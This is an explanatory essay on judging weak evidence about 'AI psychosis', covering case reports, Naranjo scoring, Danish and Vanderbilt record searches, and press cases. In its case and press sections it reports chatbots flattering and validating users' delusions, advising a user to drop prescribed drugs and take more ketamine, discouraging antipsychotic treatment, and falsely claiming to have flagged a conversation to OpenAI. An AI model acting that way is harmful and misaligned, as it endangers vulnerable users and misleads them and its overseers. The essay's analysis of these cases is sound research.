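# Reasoning from many weak evidence streams to claims about AI-caused harm

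## What the problem is, and the case of chatbot-related delusions

Claims that an AI product harms people often spread before anyone has run a large study of the harm. The evidence at that stage consists of newspaper stories, a few case reports in medical journals, models of how the product could cause harm, tests on simulated users and small experiments on real ones. No single source settles the matter, but several may support the same answer, and a reader then has to decide how much to believe. Their agreement counts for a good deal if each source would have gone wrong for its own reasons, but for much less if doctors looked for patients because of the newspaper stories and experimenters got their idea from the case reports.

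"AI psychosis" is a press label for delusions that arise or worsen during heavy use of a chatbot, and no diagnostic manual includes it. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, and a delusion, one of its main symptoms, is a false belief that resists evidence. Every kind of source listed above exists for AI psychosis, but psychiatrists who follow the subject still disagree about whether chatbots cause it. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard is "quite certain" that there is a causal relationship, but adds that his opinion is of little interest until someone tests it. John Torous, who treats psychosis at a Harvard teaching hospital, expected a wave of patients after reading the news, but it never came. In Harvard University's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026), he says that chatbots very rarely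 set off the illness. UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* sums up the view of Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist in training at the University of California, San Francisco, as "probably not".

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Østergaard is talking about people prone to mental illness, Torous about people with no history of psychosis, and Sarma about people with no underlying vulnerability.

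### Terms

An *evidence stream* is a body of evidence produced in the same way, so its items tend to share the same errors. Psychiatrists' case reports form one stream because each starts with a patient ill enough to reach a psychiatrist. Ten more case reports would not remove that limitation.

The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false:

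likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence, if the claim is false)

A newspaper story about a man who became delusional while talking to a chatbot day and night is weak evidence that chatbots cause delusions. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026), a review of the literature on such delusions, reports that ChatGPT has over 800 million weekly users. Among so many people, some will become delusional in any given week for reasons unrelated to chatbots. A reporter could probably find such a man whether or not chatbots cause delusions, so the likelihood ratio for one story is not far above 1.

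*Weak evidence* is evidence whose likelihood ratio is close to 1. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before multiplied by this ratio, however vivid the evidence is. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9. Evidence with a ratio of 1.5 moves the odds to 1.5 to 9, or about 14%. Evidence with a ratio of 20 would move them to 20 to 9, or about 69%.

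*Random error* is variation due to chance, and it shrinks with more data. For example, a clinic may see two patients with chatbot-related delusions one month and six the next, although nothing has changed. *Bias* is error in one direction, and more data does not remove it. If psychiatrists ask about chatbots only when a patient already talks about them, even data from a thousand clinics will miss the patients who use chatbots but don't mention them. Augustin and colleagues expect substantial bias of this kind in the existing reports, since the people in them were ill enough to come to the attention of a doctor or a journalist, and nobody knows how many heavy users stayed well.

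*General causation* concerns whether an exposure can cause a harm at all, and *individual causation* concerns whether it did so in a particular person. Smoking causes lung cancer, but a particular smoker's tumour may have had another cause. If a chatbot were shown to have caused delusions in even one patient, that would establish general causation for chatbots. Augustin and colleagues found no reported case that had shown this.

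### From a warning to patient records

*Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* recounts that people with psychosis have built the technology of their day into their symptoms for over a century. Psychiatrists have met delusions about radio, television, satellites and the internet. Torous points out that a psychiatrist can confidently tell a patient that the television is not talking to them, but a chatbot does talk to them and may agree with what they say. Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to agree with and validate its user *sycophancy*.

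Østergaard published the first prominent warning in August 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, as an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. According to Dolan's summary in *ChatGPT psychosis?* (2025), Østergaard argued that a chatbot seems alive while its user knows it is a machine, and that the strain of holding both thoughts could set off psychosis in predisposed people, especially when the chatbot confirms far-fetched ideas. There were no verified cases at the time, and the editorial's examples were imaginary. In one, a user believes that a foreign intelligence agency is spying through the chatbot; in another, the user has devised a plan to save the planet.

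On 4 May 2025, *Rolling Stone* ran a story about people losing relatives to "AI-fueled spiritual fantasies", and the *New York Times*, *Futurism* and the *Wall Street Journal* followed between June and August. Dolan reports that monthly views of the 2023 editorial rose from about 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June, around the time of an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model that critics found too flattering. Users, relatives and journalists had also begun writing to Østergaard about similar episodes. Some of them may have recognised their own experience in a newspaper, so the letters and the press stories are hard to treat as separate evidence. In July, Østergaard submitted a second editorial, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions: From Guesswork to Emerging Cases*, in which he called for case reports by clinicians, interviews with patients, and experiments.

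Clinicians' reports began to appear at the end of that year. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) described a 26-year-old woman who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. They knew of only one earlier report in the psychiatric literature, about a patient who developed psychosis from bromide poisoning after taking sodium bromide at a chatbot's suggestion. Two more reports followed. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) described a patient whose treatment was not working, and *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) described a man whose illness the clinicians attributed to drugs.

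On 9 February 2026, *Chatbot psychosis* (Kumari and Otermans, 2026) stated that no epidemiological or population-level studies existed. Larger sets of patient records followed. By the end of that month, Østergaard's group had published an analysis of Danish psychiatric records, which *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) covered on 24 February. In October, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) added records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee.

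Most of the other writing on the subject is theoretical. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, from August 2026, covered seven articles on AI psychosis, of which six were conceptual and one tested chatbots with scripted users. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review from the same month, treats the evidence as sufficient to suggest mechanisms but not to establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

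### Four claims under one label

Torous complains that any case involving AI now gets the label "AI psychosis". He, Matthew Flathers and Spencer Roux have proposed sorting patients by the chatbot's role: object of the delusion, amplifier of an existing illness, co-author of a harmful story, or catalyst of a new illness. Three of these roles correspond to claims people make about chatbots in general. A fourth claim, about numbers, falls outside the typology because it concerns populations rather than individual patients.

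The **content claim** is that AI appears in people's delusions. In Torous's example, a person who is developing schizophrenia decides that a chatbot has supernatural powers. Without the chatbot, the schizophrenia would probably develop anyway, around some other object. A competent description of a patient's beliefs is enough to support this claim, without evidence of what would have happened if there had been no chatbot. Given the history of radio and television in delusions, it would be surprising if the claim were false. It lends very little support to the other three claims, because AI would turn up in delusions whether or not chatbots did any harm. Bergson and colleagues put such patients in a separate category, for delusions about AI with no documented use of a chatbot.

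The **worsening claim** is that chatbots make an existing or approaching illness more severe, longer or earlier than it would otherwise have been. Torous imagines a patient who manages a diagnosed illness well until a pretend romance with a chatbot takes up their nights, and they sleep less and see less of other people. To support the claim, researchers need to compare the course of illness with and without heavy use, either in similar patients or in the same patient at different times. They also need to know whether the heavy use or the worsening came first. Sarma told UCSF Magazine about a patient with bipolar disorder who takes a lot of showers during manic episodes. The showers are an early sign of the mania and don't cause it, and long chatbot sessions could be the same kind of sign. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas describe a patient for whom sign and cause are hard to separate. The 19-year-old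 man improved little in six weeks on antipsychotic medication, and during that time he came to spend most evenings alone with an AI chatbot. The chatbot may have held back his recovery, or he may have turned to it because he was not recovering. Comparing dated chat logs with dated clinical notes would help, if the notes are detailed enough to show when the symptoms changed.

The stronger **triggering claim** is that some people with no earlier psychotic illness have had an episode that would not have occurred without the chatbot. This includes predisposed people who would otherwise have stayed well. If the chatbot only hastened an illness that would have developed anyway, the case counts as worsening. "New-onset", the usual term in case reports, describes only timing. The woman in the report by Pierre and colleagues had never been psychotic before, but she was taking a prescription stimulant,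 had gone without sleep and described a longstanding tendency to magical thinking. The clinicians suspect that similar factors were missed in press cases where nobody took a careful history. A good case for triggering therefore needs a full psychiatric, family and drug history and years of follow-up, since a first episode can be an early sign of schizophrenia that was already developing. Even this would not show what would have happened without the chatbot. A cohort study would provide better evidence if it recorded chatbot use in healthy people and then compared how many heavy and light users became ill, adjusting for sleep, drugs and family history.

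Finally, the **population claim** is that more people develop psychosis than would if chatbots did not exist. Testing it requires the rate of new cases per year in a population of known size, with diagnostic habits that stay the same before and after chatbots spread. Torous's missing wave of patients bears on this claim, but it is much weaker evidence against triggering, because a real effect can be too rare to show in the totals. If a country records 10,000 first episodes of psychosis in an ordinary year, chance alone moves the count by about 100 in either direction, so 50 additional episodes caused by chatbots would be indistinguishable from yearly variation. A rise in the totals would not prove the population claim if drug use or screening had changed in the same years. Chatbots could also trigger some episodes while helping other people avoid one, so the total might not change even though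 the triggering claim was true.

The co-author role does not match any single category in this scheme, because it concerns what a person goes on to do. Torous's example is the young man who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen, after a chatbot had encouraged his idea that he was an assassin. Whether such a case is evidence of worsening or of triggering depends on how ill the person was before the conversations began.

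Authors who use similar terms may be defending different claims. Bergson and colleagues use "AI psychosis" only for chatbot use that makes psychosis worse. Sarma prefers "AI-associated psychosis", which leaves the cause open. Augustin and colleagues use "AI-associated delusions" for false beliefs that a user and a chatbot have built up together in long exchanges, so their definition already includes an active role for the chatbot.

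### Why there is no randomised trial

The most direct test of whether chatbots trigger psychosis would be a randomised trial, which assigns people randomly to an exposure or a comparison group so that the groups otherwise differ only by chance. The first obstacle is that researchers cannot ethically give people long, flattering conversations with a chatbot to see who develops psychosis. The most informative volunteers would be those at highest risk, and a person who becomes deluded may no longer be able to judge whether to withdraw.

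The next difficulty is the trial's size. Suppose one person in 10,000 develops psychosis in a year without heavy chatbot use, and heavy use doubles that rate. With the usual 5% risk of a false positive and 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a one-year trial would need roughly 235,000 people in each group. Controlling exposure would also be difficult. Torous associates the danger with conversations of thousands of messages, which can run for weeks or months. No researcher could keep a comparison group away from free chatbots for that long, and the companies would replace the models before the trial ended.

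A chatbot company could get a large enough sample, because it can randomly assign millions of users to two versions of a model. The ethical objection would also be weaker if one version were the ordinary product and the other were more cautious. But diagnoses are in hospital records, and linking them to the company's conversation logs would require the consent of a great many people.

Østergaard proposes experiments on milder effects, in which volunteers would talk to a chatbot while researchers record changes in their thoughts, mood and brain activity. Dolan mentions versions that vary how readily the chatbot agrees. Such trials are feasible and can show cause and effect for the outcomes they measure. Applying their results to psychosis requires assuming that a small shift in a volunteer's beliefs is part of the same process that leads to delusions in a few people. That assumption calls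 for caution because Augustin and colleagues expect the process in previously healthy users to resemble being drawn into a conspiracy theory or a cult, and to differ from what happens in someone who already has a psychotic illness.

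## Clinical case reports and reviews of patient records

Without a trial, psychiatrists have to start from individual patients. Drug-safety reviewers have worked this way for decades, because many rare side effects are first noticed in a handful of people after a drug goes on sale. They ask whether the reaction began after the first dose, whether anything else could have caused it, whether it faded when the patient stopped the drug (*dechallenge*) and whether it came back when the patient resumed (*rechallenge*). Psychiatrists can ask the same questions about a chatbot case, with conversations in place of doses.

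### The case of Ms A

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes the woman who believed she could reach her dead brother, referring to her as "Ms A". She worked in medicine and understood how language models function. She took methylphenidate, a prescription stimulant, for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and venlafaxine, an antidepressant. She had no known family history of psychosis.

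She started using GPT-4o after what she called a "36-hour sleep deficit" from being on call. Early on, she asked it to help her find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years before, had left an AI version of himself that she was "supposed to find". She then spent another sleepless night pressing the chatbot to "unlock" information about him. Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that ChatGPT was testing her. Her full delusions came after she began using the chatbot, which fits the claim that it contributed to them. But she raised the idea of a hidden message from her brother so early that the illness may already have been starting when she opened the program.

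Her chat logs record the exposure in more detail than is available in most drug cases. The chatbot warned her that it could not replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. It also listed traces of him online, told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and assured her that she was not crazy. Pierre and colleagues conclude that the chatbot helped form her delusions, rather than only featuring in them. She had asked for some of these responses by telling it to use "magical realism energy".

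Her recovery is weak evidence on whether the chatbot contributed to her delusions. The hospital stopped the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant, tried three antipsychotics in turn and gave her a sedative for sleep. The delusions cleared and she went home after a week. Any of these changes might have helped, with or without a break from ChatGPT.

The recurrence cannot be attributed to any single factor, because several changed before it. After she left hospital, her psychiatrist stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the other two drugs, including the stimulant, and she went back to long conversations with ChatGPT, which she now called Alfred. Three months later, after losing sleep on a flight, she again believed that she was in contact with her brother. A clean rechallenge would have changed only one of these factors. Her account had also moved to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to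 manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues say that the second set of delusions arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement. They think this supports the possibility that its role was coincidental.

### Scoring the case

The *Naranjo scale*, which Naranjo and colleagues at the University of Toronto published in 1981, turns these questions into a score. According to LiverTox, a reference work on drug-induced liver injury from the US National Institutes of Health, a rater answers ten questions, each worth between −1 and +2 points. A total of 9 or more makes the drug a "definite" cause, 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". The scale was designed for drugs, but most of the questions also apply to chatbots. The table shows strict scores for Ms A's case, first with the chatbot as the suspected cause and then with methylphenidate.

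| Question | Possible points | Chatbot | Methylphenidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do earlier conclusive reports exist? | 0, +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Did the reaction begin after exposure? | −1, 0, +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Did it improve on stopping? | 0, +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did it return on resuming? | −1, 0, +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Could something else have caused it? | −1, 0, +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Did it return on placebo? | −1, 0, +1 | 0 | 0 |
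| Was there a toxic level in the blood? | 0, +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did it vary with the dose? | 0, +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Had the patient reacted this way before? | 0, +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is there objective confirmation? | 0, +1 | +1 | +1 |
| **Total** | −4 to +13 | **2** | **3** |

Recovery scores 0 because the rules give no point for improvement under other treatment, and an ambiguous recurrence also scores 0. Both suspects are rated "possible". Under LiverTox's instructions, raters treat the highest-scoring of several suspects as the cause, which here would be the stimulant. Its extra point is a weak basis for blaming it, because the point comes from product information that already warns of psychosis, and any new exposure would miss that point because it has no established literature.

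A more generous rater could accept the recovery and the recurrence, which would raise the chatbot's score to 5 points, or "probable". Raters often disagree in this way. Naranjo's group reported fairly good agreement among three raters on 63 cases, but LiverTox cites a later test in which two reviewers scored 225 suspected liver injuries and agreed on only 45% of them. Their kappa was 0.17, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

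The scale also assesses only one possible cause at a time. *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions*, a review of such instruments, points out that the scale does not account for interactions between drugs. An interaction is one of the more likely explanations for Ms A's case, since a stimulant, two nights without sleep and an agreeable chatbot may together have caused what none of them would have caused alone.

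Lost sleep is especially hard to score because it can be a rival cause or the way a chatbot causes harm. Ms A's first sleepless stretch came from her job, but she spent the next night with the chatbot. Caldwell and Ho (2025), in *Machine Madness*, describe a 41-year-old man who slept very little because he was working longer and longer hours with AI, and came to believe that unseen forces were targeting him for it. They suspect a loop in which the work reduced his sleep and the lack of sleep made his symptoms worse. He was also using cannabis and anabolic steroids, and had previously had a drug-induced psychosis.

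The man in Shah and Morrin's report had slept about five hours in six nights, after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. His transcript contains stronger encouragement than Ms A's. The chatbot told him that his brain was "finally unboxed" and played down the possibility of mania even after he had reached the hospital. The drugs remain the likelier cause of his illness, but there is better evidence that the chatbot contributed to his refusal of medication. It discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic that doctors had prescribed, and when he refused it he cited advice from a chatbot. Manic patients often refuse medication anyway, so this link is also uncertain, but assessing it doesn't require knowing what made him ill.

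### How often case reports turn out to be right

In *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, Venning (1982) followed up the first reports of side effects that four leading medical journals had published in 1963. Of 47 anecdotal reports, 28 had been convincing from the start. Some described a reaction within moments of the dose or at the site of an injection, and others described one that clearly recurred when the drug was given again or that fitted the drug's known pharmacology. The other 19 needed checking, and 18 years later only seven of them had been confirmed.

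Ms A's case belongs with the 19, because her relapse is ambiguous and people develop psychosis without chatbots. A plausible mechanism, such as sycophancy, does not change that. Venning found plausible arguments for some of the unconfirmed reports too, including one that contraceptive pills cause hair loss. Venning did not count later anecdotes about hair loss as confirmation, because hair loss is common anyway. In 1963, doctors also suspected that the pill caused heart attacks, which are common too. They were right, but the link was generally accepted only after 13 years and controlled studies. Seven in 19 is at best a rough guide to the odds for a claim about chatbots, because the sample is small and concerns drugs.

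A report may be unconfirmed only because nobody has tested it. Loke, Price and colleagues (2006), in *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, followed up 63 suspected side effects that five journals had published in 1997. About six years later, researchers had not examined 52 of them in any detail, and controlled studies supported three. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, followed up 56 suspected side effects that researchers had drawn from databases of side-effect reports. They found no study that confirmed any of them, and one study with evidence against a suspected effect.

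Regulators have often acted on case reports. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, found that case reports were the best evidence available before withdrawal for 330 of the 462 products (71%). The share fell from 85% for products launched in the 1950s to 35% for those launched from 2000 to 2008, although the last group contains only 26 products. The median time from first report to first withdrawal was six years. These figures don't measure how often case reports were right, because the sample excludes drugs that stayed on the market after a false alarm. Case series can mislead, as when one wrongly linked the MMR vaccine to autism.

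Thalidomide is the best-known success of case reports. In December 1961 the Australian obstetrician William McBride wrote to *The Lancet* that almost 20% of the babies born to women who had taken the drug in pregnancy had multiple severe abnormalities. In Germany the paediatrician Widukind Lenz had traced 46 mothers of babies with missing or shortened limbs. According to Sydney University Press, 41 of them had taken a thalidomide preparation in early pregnancy. Even if one in five pregnant women had been taking it, we would expect only about nine of the 46 to have done so by chance. The companies' withdrawal of the drug served as a dechallenge across whole countries, and the epidemic ended eight months later.

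The epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke explains in the James Lind Library's *Thalidomide an unanticipated adverse effect* that doctors noticed the effect because the defect was striking and had been almost unheard of. A few cases could therefore have a high likelihood ratio. McBride's later career shows how much this inference depended on the defect being rare and striking. UNSW Embryology's *William McBride* (2016) recounts that in 1981 he claimed that Debendox, another pregnancy drug, caused birth defects. The claim led to a case over falsified data, and later research cleared the drug.

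### How many cases coincidence would produce

Psychosis is not rare in the way that missing limbs are. Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, pooled studies of how often adults develop it, and the usual figure from their work is about 27 new cases per 100,000 people a year. If ChatGPT had 800 million users and no effect on anyone's mental health, the expected number of first episodes among them each year would be:

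800,000,000 × 27 ÷ 100,000 = 216,000

The user count is out of date. *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据：周活跃用户达12亿，两个月新增2亿* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report, quotes OpenAI's head of consumer products as saying ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026. That raises the expected number to 324,000 a year, or about 6,200 a week.

The incidence figure comes from years before ChatGPT existed, so it cannot include any effect of chatbots. It is still a rough average. Rates differ from place to place, which is why *Treated Incidence of Psychotic Disorders in the Multinational EU-GEI Study* measured them in 17 areas of six countries. Many users are also in their late teens and twenties, when psychosis often begins, and that would raise the number. A rate half as high would still give 162,000 cases a year.

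Most of these people would be light users whom nobody would call cases of AI psychosis. Suppose one user in 100 talks to the chatbot for hours a day, and such users have only the average risk. About 3,240 of them would have a first episode each year by coincidence, or roughly nine a day. Coincidence would also produce episodes soon after first use. IT之家 reports that ChatGPT gained 200 million weekly users in two months. If all of them were new to chatbots, about 1,000 would have a first episode within a week of starting, as Ms A apparently did. People who are becoming ill may also be drawn to chatbots, which would make the real number higher even if chatbots caused no harm.

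None of this shows that chatbots are harmless. If heavy use doubled the risk, it would cause another 3,240 episodes a year among those heavy users, but the total for all users would rise by only 1%. The calculation also covers only the overlap between use and illness. It doesn't change what a chat log shows about how a belief developed, and it leaves out people who were already ill, the group the worsening claim is about. To interpret a growing number of cases, researchers need to know the size of the population they came from.

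### Searching patient records

For *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients* (2025), Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the notes of about 54,000 people seen by the Central Denmark Region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings generated by ChatGPT. Of more than ten million notes, 181 notes from 126 patients contained one of the terms. Two of the researchers read these notes independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

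They judged that chatbot use had potentially harmed 38 patients, or about seven in every 10,000. Delusions were the main problem for 11, suicidal thoughts or self-harm for six, and eating disorders for five. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness.

The standard for "potentially harmful" was low. A chatbot qualified even if it was only the object of a delusion, so some of the 11 cases may support only the content claim. In other respects the study must have undercounted. Petrova notes that staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots, and a search of this kind can't find patients who never mentioned one. It also misses notes with wording like "talks to an AI all night" or with only a rival product's name, and it leaves out everyone who never reached psychiatric care. In Aarhus University's *New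 research*, Østergaard calls the 38 "the tip of the iceberg", but he also thinks that growing awareness among staff explains part of the rise in such notes.

Press coverage had little time to influence these notes, since the search period ended less than six weeks after the *Rolling Stone* story. But the study is not fully independent of the original warning, because Østergaard leads the group that did the rating, and colleagues in the region may have known of his 2023 editorial and watched for such patients.

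The Vanderbilt study began after clinicians there noticed more patients with AI-related delusions and checked the records to see how common these cases were, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Torous had the opposite impression in Boston. If only hospitals that suspect a cluster look for one, the published rates will be too high for hospitals in general.

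Bergson and colleagues searched notes from December 2022 to mid-April 2026 for a set of AI-related keywords and kept only patients with a diagnosis of psychotic disorder. This left 73 people out of 215,712 who had received mental health care. Two raters sorted them into three groups: 17 whose use of AI was neutral, such as looking up recipes; 28 with AI in their delusions but no documented chatbot use; and 28 with AI psychosis. The raters agreed on 86% of cases, and a third researcher settled the rest. The 28 people with AI psychosis are 0.013% of the 215,712 patients. The share among patients with psychosis must be higher, because most people in mental health care do not have a psychotic disorder.

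The raters then assigned the chatbot in each of the 28 cases a role from the typology by Flathers, Roux and Torous. They rated it an amplifier of existing symptoms in 18 cases (64%), the object of the delusion in six and a catalyst in three. No case fitted the co-author role, and one fitted none of the four. Patients entered the group because a rater had already judged, from a clinician's note alone, that the chatbot made things worse, so the 64% is not an independent finding that chatbots worsen psychosis. Bergson and colleagues say that nobody has validated the rating system clinically.

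Of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with eight (29%) of those who had AI-themed delusions without documented AI use. This is consistent with there being only three catalysts, because the catalyst role requires a previously healthy person. Of the 28 patients, 24 had received outpatient treatment before, so at least 13 of the 17 in a first episode already had a psychiatric history.

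Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in early psychosis are "hungry for answers" and turn to chatbots to understand what is happening to them. That is plausible, and it would make an agreeable chatbot dangerous in early psychosis. The result could also come from how doctors take notes, because the two groups differ in whether someone recorded that the patient used a chatbot. Doctors tend to take a longer history from a new patient than from one they have treated for ten years, so they would record chatbot use more often for new patients. Age could also contribute. The median age was 27.5 in the AI psychosis group and 36.5 in the comparison group, and younger adults are more likely both to use chatbots and to be having a first episode.

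### Cases after the release of GPT-4o

Clinicians documented 24 of the 28 Vanderbilt cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. An earlier preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, cited this timing in interpreting its results and called the model "more sycophantic". The published version notes the timing but says the study's design cannot establish causation.

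The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because far more people were using ChatGPT after GPT-4o's release. The study covers about 17 months before the release and 23 after it, so at a constant rate, 16 of the 28 cases would have come after the release. But weekly users rose from 100 million about a year after ChatGPT's launch to 200 million in August 2024, 800 million in October 2025 and 900 million in February 2026, according to a Korean news report, *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (문, 2026). Assuming steady growth between those dates, nearly nine-tenths of all ChatGPT use in the study period came after GPT-4o's release. If cases had simply followed use, 24 or 25 of the 28 would have come after it, which is what Bergson and colleagues found.

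This estimate assumes that use around Nashville grew as it did worldwide. It also ignores that clinicians became much more aware of the subject once the press took it up in 2025, which would have made later cases more likely to enter the notes. But if GPT-4o had doubled the risk per user, there would have been about 26 late cases instead of 24 or 25, and 28 patients are far too few to detect that difference. The notes name ChatGPT in only 15 of the cases, so some of the other patients may never have used GPT-4o. A better test would use chat logs to establish which model each patient was using when the symptoms changed, and would check whether cases per user fell after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default.

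## News reports, court filings and counts of cases

Journalists described chatbot-related delusions months before psychiatrists published their first cases. Pierre and colleagues open their report on Ms A by noting that the media had been covering similar stories. People enter hospital records by reaching a psychiatrist and news stories by reaching a reporter. Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, the two best-documented press cases, reached reporters by different routes.

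### Two men and their transcripts

The New York Times' *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling* (2025) describes Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan who used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal questions. In May 2025, soon after a difficult break-up, he began discussing with it the theory that the world is a computer simulation. He spent the next week believing he lived in a false universe, and talked to the chatbot for up to 16 hours a day while still going to work. When he accused it of lying, ChatGPT replied that it had manipulated him and told him to alert OpenAI and the press. It suggested he contact Kashmir Hill, who later wrote the article.

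Hill's colleagues had received quite a few messages from people whose chatbots had told them to blow the whistle. Reporters are therefore much more likely to hear from people whose delusions give them a public mission than from people who have become frightened and withdrawn, or who think journalists are part of the plot. This may partly explain why hidden truths and urgent warnings recur in press cases.

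Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter near Toronto, came forward after his delusion had ended. A question about pi had led to 300 hours of conversation over 21 days, during which ChatGPT persuaded him that he had found a formula that could take down the internet. He tried to warn the US National Security Agency and other bodies, and only one person answered. He then described the theory to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true close to zero. Reporters found him through a comment on Reddit, according to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a reprint of a *New York Times* story from August 2025. Torres, however, still believed when his story appeared that he was corresponding with a sentient AI, so his account needed checking against other evidence.

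Both men gave their conversations to reporters. Torres's transcript for the week ran to more than 2,000 pages. Brooks exported his whole history, and the reporters analysed the part that began with a discussion of pi, in which he had written 90,000 words and ChatGPT more than a million. They read hundreds of pages, used AI systems to summarise the rest and wrote code to check the statistics. They found that Brooks had asked for a reality check more than 50 times and that ChatGPT had reassured him each time.

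Researchers can also use a transcript to check what a company says about its product. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company tries to cut off conversations that go down a rabbit hole, or to suggest that the user think about something else. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who reviewed hundreds of pages of Brooks's chat, saw no sign of this. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later studied the same log. Nolan (2025) reported in *“AI妄想症”正在蔓延,聊天机器人开始忽悠用户*, an article in the Chinese edition of *Fortune*, that Adler found ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI. No survey would have included a question about that. One authentic transcript is enough to prove that a chatbot can behave this way, but it is weak evidence about what made the user ill.

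ChatGPT wrote that it had done this only to Torres, and when he kept pressing, it wrote that there were 12 other victims. These statements are generated text, so they are not a reason to add 12 people to a count of cases.

### What reporters could not see

The *Times* cited no medical records for Torres's psychiatric history. It relied on Torres and his mother, who said that he had never had an illness likely to make him lose touch with reality. He was already taking sleeping pills, an anti-anxiety medication and ketamine, an anaesthetic that can cause hallucinations and a sense of unreality. ChatGPT told him to give up the first two and take more ketamine, and he did. These drug changes may have done more damage than anything ChatGPT led him to believe. In that case, the chatbot would still have contributed to his illness, but its sycophancy about the simulation would not be the main explanation.

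On the day the story came out, the technology writer John Gruber (2025) accepted that ChatGPT had fed Torres's delusions but saw no evidence that it had caused them. He took the medicines as a sign that Torres was already unwell. Gruber is right about the lack of evidence for causation, so in the terms used earlier, the story supports worsening better than triggering. But he reads too much into the medicines, because plenty of people take something for sleep or anxiety without being close to psychosis. The transcript also contains slight evidence that Torres was not already unwell. When ChatGPT asked early on whether reality had ever seemed to glitch, he answered that it had not really, though he did sense a wrongness about the world.

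Experts disagree about whether Brooks was psychotic. Vasan saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, and considered his cannabis use significant because cannabis can cause psychosis. Brooks replied that he had smoked for decades without trouble, although he smoked more as the conversation became stressful. A therapist who began seeing him in July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Vasan had read the chat but had not treated him, and the therapist met him only after he had stopped believing in the formula. His case looks more like being taken in by a persuasive fraud than like schizophrenia. Some of his friends had also believed in the formula, and he dropped it after another chatbot contradicted it and ChatGPT then backed down.

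Most press cases come with less documentation than these. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) analysed 71 news articles about 36 cases. Of the 61 articles coded for type of evidence, 34 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots, eight on relatives and seven on lawsuits. One relied on police or medical documents. In 38 of the 71 articles the person's psychiatric history was missing or unknown, and only four articles explicitly mentioned an alternative explanation.

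These figures count articles, so a death that ten outlets cover counts ten times. The most striking result, that 35 of 61 articles concerned a suicide, may therefore reflect fewer than 35 suicides. The researchers screened the first 100 Google News results for each search, and the earliest article they included dates from 16 September 2025, after the original stories about Torres and Brooks.

### What the counts measure

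The best-known count comes from the Human Line Project, a support group founded by Etienne Brisson, a business coach in Quebec. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a relative of Brisson's had become convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and was hospitalized involuntarily for three weeks. Brisson launched the project at the end of March 2025, while the relative was still in hospital, according to Patriquin's *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI*. Brooks was an early member and became the group's first employee.

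By March 2026 the project had collected stories from 22 countries, including 15 suicides, 90 hospitalisations and six arrests, according to figures from *The Guardian* that Irish Tech News quotes. People send in their stories themselves, and AMI-Québec, a mental health charity, describes the stories as anonymous. Anonymity protects families but makes it hard to spot duplicates, such as when a patient and a sister both write in. The group vets people who join its meetings, a practice that The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* traces to early trolling. Vetting can keep out hoaxers, but it is no substitute for a psychiatric history. Membership is a poor guide to the number of cases because friends and relatives also belong.

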